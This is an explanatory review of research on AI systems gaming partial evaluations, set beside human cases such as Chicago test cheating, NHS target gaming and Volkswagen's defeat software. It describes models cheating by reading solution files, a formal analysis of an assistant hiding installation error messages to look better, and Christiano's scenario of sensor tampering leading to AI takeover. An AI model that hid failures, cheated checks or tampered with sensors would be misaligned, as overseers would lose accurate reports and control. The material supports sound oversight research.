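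All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0 to 1.8 percent. That increase alone could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that chance explains increases in all 13 models.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard it was to do the work and how hard it was to cheat. Five models played Wordle and two other puzzles, with access to a file system that contained the solution and the game's source code, which had a bug they could exploit. As the puzzles became harder, most of the models cheated more. When the researchers made the solution harder to find by burying it among decoy files or encrypting it, the models cheated less.

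A harder task doesn't always lead to more cheating, because cheating can become harder too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat did so less on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one, apparently because cheating successfully was harder there. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found less cheating on larger datasets, where the honest pattern is easier to learn. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), more of the eight models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve than on other tasks.

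These experiments show what finished models do when a shortcut is available, so they don't show how often models would find such shortcuts during training. Much of the cheating also produced correct answers, so an evaluator would be wrong only about how the model got them. Some of it may not have been cheating, since Roth and colleagues counted any reading of the solution file, and a model might open it for reasons other than cheating.

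### More capable systems improve at both

Greater capability makes a system better at honest work, which should reduce the advantage of faking, but it also makes the system better at producing fakes that pass for honest work.

Stroebl and colleagues took AI-written programs that had passed a standard set of tests and ran them through a more thorough set. Programs from weaker models failed more often. Iyengar measured what share of incorrect programs passed the standard tests. That share rose with model ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to catch.

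An example with invented success rates shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the weaker model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time, the stronger one does so 90 percent of the time, and every correct program passes. If incorrect programs pass at Iyengar's rates, about 12 percent of the weaker model's passing programs would be wrong, but only about 3 percent of the stronger model's. If people then gave the stronger model problems so hard that it too succeeded only 10 percent of the time, and its incorrect programs still passed at the same rate, about 74 percent of its passing programs would be wrong.

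On a fixed set of tasks, then, greater ability can make passing results more trustworthy. *SpecBench* (2026), which tested agents on long programming projects, is consistent with this. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the stronger ones did better on hidden tests. Even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Incorrect programs can pass by accident, so these figures reflect how often incorrect work passes, whether or not the model intended to fake it. People also tend to give more capable systems harder work, so their passing results stay more trustworthy only if their ability keeps up with the difficulty.

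Christiano similarly argues that it may be fairly easy to build sensors that random actions would almost never corrupt, but a system that proposes coherent, purposeful actions is more likely than random actions to succeed at tampering as well as at its task. There is also always one simple plan for tampering, which is to build another agent to do it.

### Long success before a sudden failure

One response is to make faking harder, which Thaman did by restricting access to files and checking each step more strictly, among other measures. The share of runs with shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. But Thaman expects diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle shortcuts.

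Christiano worries that a series of such improvements could bring a long stretch of good results, then a sudden catastrophe in which AI systems take control from humanity. Suppose engineers improve the SmartVault's camera until only one plan in a million can fool it, but the faked picture still looks slightly better than the real one. A search through 10,000 plans will then choose tampering about 1 percent of the time. The chance rises to 63 percent for a million plans and over 99.99 percent for ten million. Engineers could therefore see years of good results from small searches and have little warning that a large one would probably choose tampering.

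If the faked and real pictures look identical, the same improvement gives lasting protection. The system would choose tampering in only about one in 10,000 ties, however many plans it considered. If the faked pictures look better, making faking rarer only delays the problem, unless engineers can make faking impossible or keep the search small.

Christiano thinks hardening may let people manage the problem for a long time, perhaps even with AI systems well beyond human ability. He notes that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. But he is frightened by the idea of a world where the most capable AI systems would all tamper with their sensors if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical power stops them. He argues that such a world would be vulnerable to a single mistaken assumption or an outside shock.

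## Can it be proved that such training rewards misleading the evaluator?

The SmartVault calculations used invented figures for how common faked results are and how good they look, but Lang and colleagues proved a result that doesn't depend on such figures. They compared the policy that is truly best with the policy that scores best when evaluators see only part of what happened. They proved that if the two policies differ in both true value and score, the best-scoring one makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, gives up real value to keep them from underestimating its results, or does both. Only the first is deception, and the proof does not determine which of these a given system will do.

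### What the training maximizes

In the model, an AI agent passes through a sequence of states s, such as the steps of installing a program. Each state has a reward that reflects what the evaluator really cares about, and the true return G(s) is the sum of those rewards. A policy's true value J is the average of G over the sequences the policy produces.

The evaluator sees only the observations, O(s), and has to guess the rest. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they assign to a sequence s′ after seeing those observations. The apparent return is

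G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum covers every sequence s′ that might have occurred. In words, the evaluator thinks of everything that could have happened and averages the true returns, giving more weight to what seems more likely. Suppose a safe diamond is worth 100 and a stolen one is worth nothing. If someone who sees the diamond on camera is 95 percent sure it is there, G_obs is 95, whether the picture is real or fake.

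J_obs is the average of G_obs over the sequences a policy produces. It measures how good the policy's results look, while J measures how good they are.

Ordinary RLHF maximizes J_obs. In the mathematical model, evaluators choose between two sequences by comparing apparent returns, using the same formula that the reward model uses to predict their choices. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluators had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model's scores will match G_obs, apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the ranking. The same problem arises in direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

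### How a worse policy can look better

An evaluator can be wrong about a sequence in two directions:

- The overestimation error, E⁺(s), is how far G_obs(s) lies above G(s), or zero if it does not.
- The underestimation error, E⁻(s), is how far G_obs(s) lies below G(s), or zero if it does not.

Averaging these over the sequences a policy produces gives the policy's two errors. Lang and colleagues then define the two faults by comparing the policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value, J, are both lower than the reference policy's.

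Overjustification gives evaluators a more accurate picture but makes the overall result worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. A student who spends the whole hour on past work leaves the advisor better informed but gets less out of the meeting.

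Their main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when each state always produces the same observation, the truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs, and the policy with the highest J_obs is not truly best. Under these conditions, the policy with the highest J_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Taking averages gives

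J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The policy that training prefers looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so it has a larger gap between J_obs and J on the left-hand side. The right-hand side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. If there is more overestimation, this is deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If there is less underestimation, this is overjustification, because J is also lower.

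Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and evaluators always judge it correctly. If training prefers a policy worth 7, that policy must look worth more than 10, say 12, so evaluators are overestimating it. Now suppose evaluators underestimate the best policy, so that it looks worth only 6. Training could then prefer a policy that is worth 7 and looks worth 7, which is the wrong choice even though that policy deceives nobody.

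*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) expresses the same idea with a single quantity, the evaluation error J_obs − J. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the better policy's by at least the difference in their true values.

The theorem is almost true by definition, because if something looks better and is worse, the evaluators' errors must account for the difference. The claim that RLHF maximizes J_obs is more substantial. The theorem doesn't show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one. It also doesn't cover the case in which a fake looks exactly as good as the real thing, because the honest policy then also has the highest J_obs.

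### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues work through the software assistant example. The assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. After installing the driver, it can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a setting that hides error messages. The evaluator sees only the log.

The driver is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes concealment. Suppose r is 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped early or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

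| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best policy is to show errors. At 50 percent suspicion, however, evaluators think hiding them is best and overestimate that policy by 1.5 points on average, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation.

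The threshold comes from comparing the evaluator's scores for a visible error and for silence. A visible error scores 1 − 5 = −4. Silence is worth 1 if the assistant stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability q gives silence an expected score of 1 − 6q. Hiding errors therefore gets a higher score as long as 1 − 6q is greater than −4, which is true until suspicion reaches five sixths, or about 83 percent.

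In general, hiding a failure stops being worthwhile when suspicion reaches 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty in points for hiding it. The threshold is 50 percent for an extra penalty of 5 points and 20 percent for one of 20. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold, because the two policies differ only when it fails. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different penalties and levels of suspicion, the agents switched policies exactly at this threshold.

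### When suspicion backfires

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA now has only a 10 percent chance of installing successfully. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, while trying CUDA and showing any error is worth −2.5. But at 90 percent suspicion, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the evaluator takes the silence for a hidden failure. Training then favors overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything.

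If suspicion is below 83 percent, training favors hiding errors instead. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best but never looks best, because an assistant that stops always leaves a silent log, while one that tries and hides errors leaves either the same silent log or a visible success. This supports the earlier point that the pressure to deceive is likely to be strongest on tasks the system can't do.

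In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package. This time a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant asks for detailed logging, while a failure always shows. Success is worth 5 points, failure costs 1, and a detailed log of a success costs 1 because the user doesn't want to read it. Here trust means the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. With a 50 percent chance of success, the values on top of the Python installation are:

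| After installing Python, the assistant | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator's trust is below 30 percent, training produces an assistant that writes needless logs, which reduce the real value by half a point but mislead nobody. Above 30 percent, it produces an assistant that never tries to install NumPy but receives credit anyway. Quiet installation is the best policy, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust, because stopping always leaves a clean log and trying to install sometimes leaves an error.

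The examples are deliberately tiny, and Lang and colleagues chose the rewards. The examples show that both faults can occur in an ordinary task, and that telling evaluators to be more skeptical can replace one fault with the other.

### What if the training knows what evaluators believe?

Suppose the developers knew exactly what evaluators see and what they conclude from it. When an evaluator praises a log that shows no errors, the training algorithm could then apply that praise to the success the evaluator imagined rather than to what actually happened.

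Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes what would remain unknown about the true return even with unlimited feedback. Two return functions lead to the same evaluator choices if they differ by a constant plus some function G′. This G′ must be a sum of rewards for individual states, as the true return is, and must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible observation. The set of such G′ is called the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero function, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

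In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned on the setting that hides errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 points on average. The feedback fits equally well whether each is worth 10 or success is worth 20 with the setting on and nothing with it off. A system that settled on the second interpretation would learn to hide errors even though it modeled the evaluator correctly.

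In the NumPy example, the evaluator's feedback is enough to work out the value of a quiet success. Only the silent log leaves the evaluator unsure, because it could mean a quiet success or an assistant that stopped after Python. Since returns are sums of rewards for states, feedback on the other logs determines the value of stopping. The value of a quiet success can then be calculated from that and the evaluator's rating of the silent log.

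Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of training in four simulated cases.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator | Ordinary RLHF | Training that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA and shows errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly (best) |

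Modeling the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF produced it in none. But the theory guarantees success only for the two NumPy cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback there was also ambiguous. The simulation also had advantages that real training lacks. The reward model was trained on the exact probabilities of a simulated evaluator's choices for all 28 pairs of possible sequences, and the training algorithm used an exact model of that evaluator's beliefs.

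Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return. But modeling beliefs can do harm when there is ambiguity. In one of their examples, some interpretations that fit the feedback perfectly lead to policies even worse than the one that maximizes J_obs.

In practice, nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the object or whether a proof is correct. The evaluator judges an outcome by adding up the features they believe it has, weighted by how much they value each one. This model also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's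 beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the value of every combination of features that can occur.

An evaluator who praises the robot hand's fake grasp believes they saw a real one. A training algorithm that accounted for this belief could reward real grasps from then on, but to tell them from fake ones it would need information about the object that the evaluator lacked. For Lang and Forré, it is enough that a model's features can be converted into the evaluator's by a linear formula consistent with the evaluator's beliefs, so the model doesn't need an exact copy of those features. They suggest adapting large AI models for this purpose but have not tested the idea.

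### How much depends on the assumptions

Real training has limited data and rarely finds the best-scoring policy. With limited data, the reward model makes errors of its own, so it could score a misleading policy higher or lower than an evaluator would. The main step of the proof applies to any two policies, even if neither is the best-scoring one, so if training makes results look better while making them worse, at least one of the two faults must have appeared. But training can also improve both the results and how they look, especially early on, and then the proof doesn't apply.

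The theorem also requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same. If observations are noisy, the proof that RLHF maximizes J_obs no longer works. Evaluators can still misjudge what they see, so noisy observations are not necessarily safe. The model also leaves out systems that report their own results to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely tells the owner that the assets are growing, but don't analyze such cases.

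They assume that evaluators weigh the possibilities sensibly and choose accordingly, apart from some randomness. They consider this optimistic, because real people make further mistakes. Even a cleverer way for evaluators to choose would not always help. In one of their examples, an agent can choose A, B or C. C is the best outcome, but B looks identical to it, and an attempt to reach C occasionally ends in A. If the feedback favors the appearance that B and C share, the agent will choose B, which produces that appearance every time. Otherwise it will choose A, so no way of rating the two appearances leads it to choose C.

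The most important assumption is that the evaluator does not know the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows which policy produced the results and reasons perfectly about its environment. Such an evaluator could still misjudge a single result, but their errors would average out. In the CUDA example, they would know that an assistant that always tries CUDA and hides errors leaves a silent log only when the installation fails. They would value that policy at its true 3 points, so showing errors would score higher, at 3.5.

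Nobody has such complete knowledge of a large AI system, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. But evaluators who discover that an assistant hides failures will become more suspicious of silent logs, and in the CUDA example 84 percent suspicion would be enough to remove the incentive to hide them. The theorem treats evaluators' beliefs as fixed, so it applies best when the policy changes faster than their understanding of it.

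*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Developers might therefore improve feedback by telling evaluators more about the system. But the study concerned beliefs about what an agent can do, and an evaluator who knows that a system is capable may still not know that it hides errors.

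An assistant can hide information without engaging in deceptive inflation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that pursue the same goal as the person they help. Such an assistant may still do best by suppressing some observations, because this can communicate something only the assistant knows. For example, it might leave a broken version of a program off a list so that the user won't choose it. However, the user loses information that could have been useful. Under Lang and colleagues' definition, this is deceptive inflation only if it makes the evaluator overestimate the results more and thereby raises the apparent score.

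### Neglect without deception

Earlier work shows how incomplete measures can cause harm even if nobody holds a false belief. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot in a world where people value several attributes and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can always gain by moving resources to the attributes in the proxy. In their example, a content recommendation system has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. A system that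 maximizes only revenue and engagement quality will raise both to about 7.1 and reduce the others to 0, so the total falls to about 14.1.

Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this depends on how low the neglected attributes can go. If all four attributes in the example had started at 3, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1, and people would have gained from the incomplete proxy. The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, that the world now is better than any world in which some particular neglected attribute is at its minimum. If this condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The example meets it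 when the attributes start at 5 but not when they start at 3.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It starts from five assumptions, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation covers only some of them. These assumptions imply that an optimized agent will put too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation misses. The paper also argues that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows much faster than evaluators' capacity to check them, so the share of quality that evaluation covers falls toward zero. This is less worrying for tasks where one check covers many interactions. For example, testing whether a finished program gives the right answer can catch errors no matter which combination of tools caused them.

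Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further assumptions, people can avoid these losses by regularly updating the proxy to include whatever has come to matter most. In their model, the person sees the full state of the world before each update. If an evaluator sees only part of it, a system that has learned to make neglected attributes look healthy would leave them with no apparent reason to change the proxy.

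## What happens when people and organizations are judged by measures?

The agents in these theorems only maximize a score. People are less single-minded, but schools, hospitals and factories have long had to satisfy evaluators who see only part of their work. Christiano drew on such institutions for his failure stories. Researchers have measured how often people in them fake results and tested ways to stop it.

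### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979, first published in 1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell drew two "pessimistic laws" from the American experience with social programs. The more people use a statistic to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." People now quote the two laws together as Campbell's law.

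One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could avoid recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably had not committed. Both practices corrupt the statistic, but trading lighter sentences for confessions also corrupts justice, because the burglar who confesses to the most crimes gets the best deal.

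Goodhart's law makes the narrower claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it after the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. In the thermostat example, the thermometer normally gives a good idea of how warm the room is. As Goodhart's law would predict, it stops doing so if a policy learns to heat only the corner where the thermometer hangs. Campbell's law adds that the rest of the room may end up colder than if nobody had made the reading a target.

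Both laws can hold without anyone lying. Campbell notes that Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and the smallest when planners counted nails. But pressure can also lead to fraud. In an education experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores improved taught the pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test.

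Campbell thought the pressure on a statistic could matter more than the safeguards around it. Chicago had elaborate precautions against fraud in its vote counts and few in its census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Neither law specifies how much pressure will corrupt a measure, or how badly.

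### Paying for the part that shows

Economists have worked out how neglect can arise even when everyone understands the measure's limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A simple version of the model goes as follows:

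1. A teacher divides the day between basic skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which nothing measures. An hour of either takes the same effort.
2. The teacher enjoys working up to a point, say eight hours a day, and will work that long for a fixed salary. With no reason to prefer either task, the teacher divides the time however the school asks.
3. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. An hour on basic skills now earns extra money and an hour on curiosity earns none, so the teacher spends every hour on basic skills and also works longer.

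Suppose the value to students is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Under the fixed salary, four hours on each produce a value of 16. With the bonus, the teacher might work ten hours, all on the tested task, and produce a value of 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a fixed wage, however accurately the test measures the other task.

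Most tasks don't compete so completely. In the more general version of the model, if the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

V₁ − kV₂,

where V₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work and V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The number k is how much unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If V₁ is 10, V₂ is 8 and k is one half, the best bonus is 6. If V₂ rises to 20, the best bonus is zero. But if the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the school should pay more than the measured work is worth by itself.

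Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, typically kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants usually received no bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model because a franchisee also loses money if the restaurant's long-term value declines, whereas an employed manager with a sales bonus could neglect that value.

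Nobody in the basic model holds a false belief, since the school can predict exactly what teachers will neglect. The model therefore supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of neglect more than an account of deception. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that an agent might manipulate the measure. The employer then has to weigh the waste this causes against the real work a bonus encourages.

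The proposed remedy of weaker incentives resembles the RLHF penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. Weaker incentives help only because the teacher does useful work without a bonus. A language model that has learned from human writing may also do good work that its evaluators never notice, and weaker optimization would preserve more of it. A simulated robot that starts out moving at random has no good behavior to preserve.

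### When nobody is fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why exaggeration may continue even if evaluators learn to expect it and discount it. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting back on client service that would have built loyalty. Investors see the earnings but not the cuts.

1. Investors use current earnings to predict future earnings, so higher earnings raise the share price.
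2. Managers care about the current price, perhaps because they plan to sell some of their shares. They secretly borrow from next year's earnings, even though each extra dollar costs more to repay than the last.
3. Investors know this happens. If they expect the company to have added $5 million, they subtract $5 million from whatever it reports.
4. If the manager has added $5 million, investors value the company correctly. But if the manager has added nothing, they undervalue it.

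Managers keep borrowing until the cost of one more dollar outweighs the benefit of a higher share price. At that point, repaying the last dollar costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return that investors require, π is the share of their stock that managers are about to sell, and a is the weight investors give to current earnings when predicting future ones. If managers sell nothing, the cost is 1 + r, which is the efficient level. If r is 10 percent, π is 10 percent and a is one half, the cost is about $1.83 instead of $1.10. These managers would give up hidden investments with returns as high as 83 percent a year to make current earnings look better.

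Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect them to, but then any manager who started inflating them would fool the market.

This qualifies what Lang and colleagues proved about evaluators who know the policy. Such evaluators make no errors on average, and neither do Stein's investors. Yet the waste continues because investors subtract the same amount whatever a particular manager does, so adding another dollar still raises the price. In the software example, by contrast, suspicion lowered the value of a silent log but not of a visible error, so a suspicious enough evaluator would prefer to see the error. Evaluators who only mark every result down by the same amount may no longer be deceived, but they still reward exaggeration.

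### Altered answers in Chicago

*Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt's 2003 study of Chicago's public schools, provides good evidence on how often people falsify results. Jacob and Levitt examined third to seventh graders' answers to every question on the tests they took between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had cheated. One was an unusually large rise in a class's scores, followed by a small rise or a fall the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions.

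Suspicious answers and large swings in scores can each have an innocent explanation. The two were largely unrelated in most classrooms, but large swings were far more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

In spring 2002 the school district let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the rise in reading scores since the previous year, on both the original test and the retest a few weeks later. The citywide average rise on the original test was 14.3 points.

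| Classrooms | Rise on original test | Rise on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classrooms with large but honest gains kept them, while those suspected of cheating lost more than half of theirs. The classrooms in the second row are perhaps more worrying, because they had seemed about average when their students had really learned much less. Someone who investigated only remarkable results would have missed them.

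Cheating responded to incentives. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation if too few students met national norms in reading, and to hold back students in certain grades who did badly on the tests. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. For a class well below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on any one test by 0.43 percentage points and holding students back raised it by 0.65, from a typical rate of 1.1 percent. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classrooms that combined grades, where a cheater would have to handle two different tests.

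The teachers cheated more when honest success was harder and less when cheating was harder, much like the AI agents in Thaman's experiments. But even with these incentives, Jacob and Levitt's method found no sign of serious cheating in the great majority of classrooms, though it misses many moderate cases. When Jacob and Levitt themselves changed six answers for half the class, the method detected less than 60 percent of the cases. When they scattered the changes instead of making them in one block, it detected 34 percent.

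### Real and reported progress in English health care

In the early 2000s the English health service gave each of its local organizations, known as trusts, an annual star rating based on about 50 targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror," managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

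Some of this improvement was false. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" their response times to meet the limit. The number of responses normally falls gradually as times get longer, but in the altered records it jumped at eight minutes, apparently because someone had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine. In other cases the times were accurate but misleading. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could treat them within four hours of letting them in.

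Patient surveys offer a rough check on the emergency figures. Officially, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the rise suggests that care did get faster, though not as fast as the official figures implied.

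The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments without needing a false report. It did so by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the improvement was real. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of the organizations examined had gamed the targets. They suspect that gaming spreads because honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

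### Cheating the instrument

Volkswagen got the same effect as sensor tampering without touching the measuring device. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The testing equipment correctly recorded clean exhaust, but the reading did not show what the car would emit on the road.

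Yacobucci (2015) reported in a note for the US Congress that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. The cars dated back to the 2009 model year, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that federal and California regulators uncovered the software after outside researchers raised questions about how much the cars emitted in actual use. The researchers, at West Virginia University, had carried out an independent analysis in 2014 with the International Council on Clean Transportation. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the problem, because the software could detect that test.

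In China, automatic monitoring exposed a similar gap on a much larger scale. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied cities that automated their air pollution monitors, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings. Cities switched on different days, and real pollution was unlikely to jump on each of those days, so a sudden change in the reported figures would most likely come from the reporting.

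Reported levels of PM₁₀, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Reported levels rose in more than 70 percent of cities, but only 33 cities had statistically significant increases. An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues (2020) found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Equipment that gave higher readings could explain part of the pattern, but it would not obviously explain the link with poverty.

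Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that the false figures had led people to think the air was cleaner than it was and to protect themselves too little.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client, and this corrupted the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial that repaired the measurements by changing this arrangement.

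The trial covered 473 plants. The report by Duflo and colleagues for the organization that funded it says that 233 of them came under a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward a favorable report.
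- Teams from local engineering colleges revisited a random 20 percent of the audited plants, without warning, and took the same measurements again. Auditors knew the odds of such a check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely described as meeting the standard fell significantly. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

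The fall in pollution matters most for the argument about AI. The researchers did not pay plants to pollute less, and the regulator could not use the repeat measurements to punish them. But plants that could no longer count on a false report had more reason to cut their emissions. Better evaluators therefore changed the plants' behavior as well as describing it more accurately. The experiment introduced the changes to evaluation together, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

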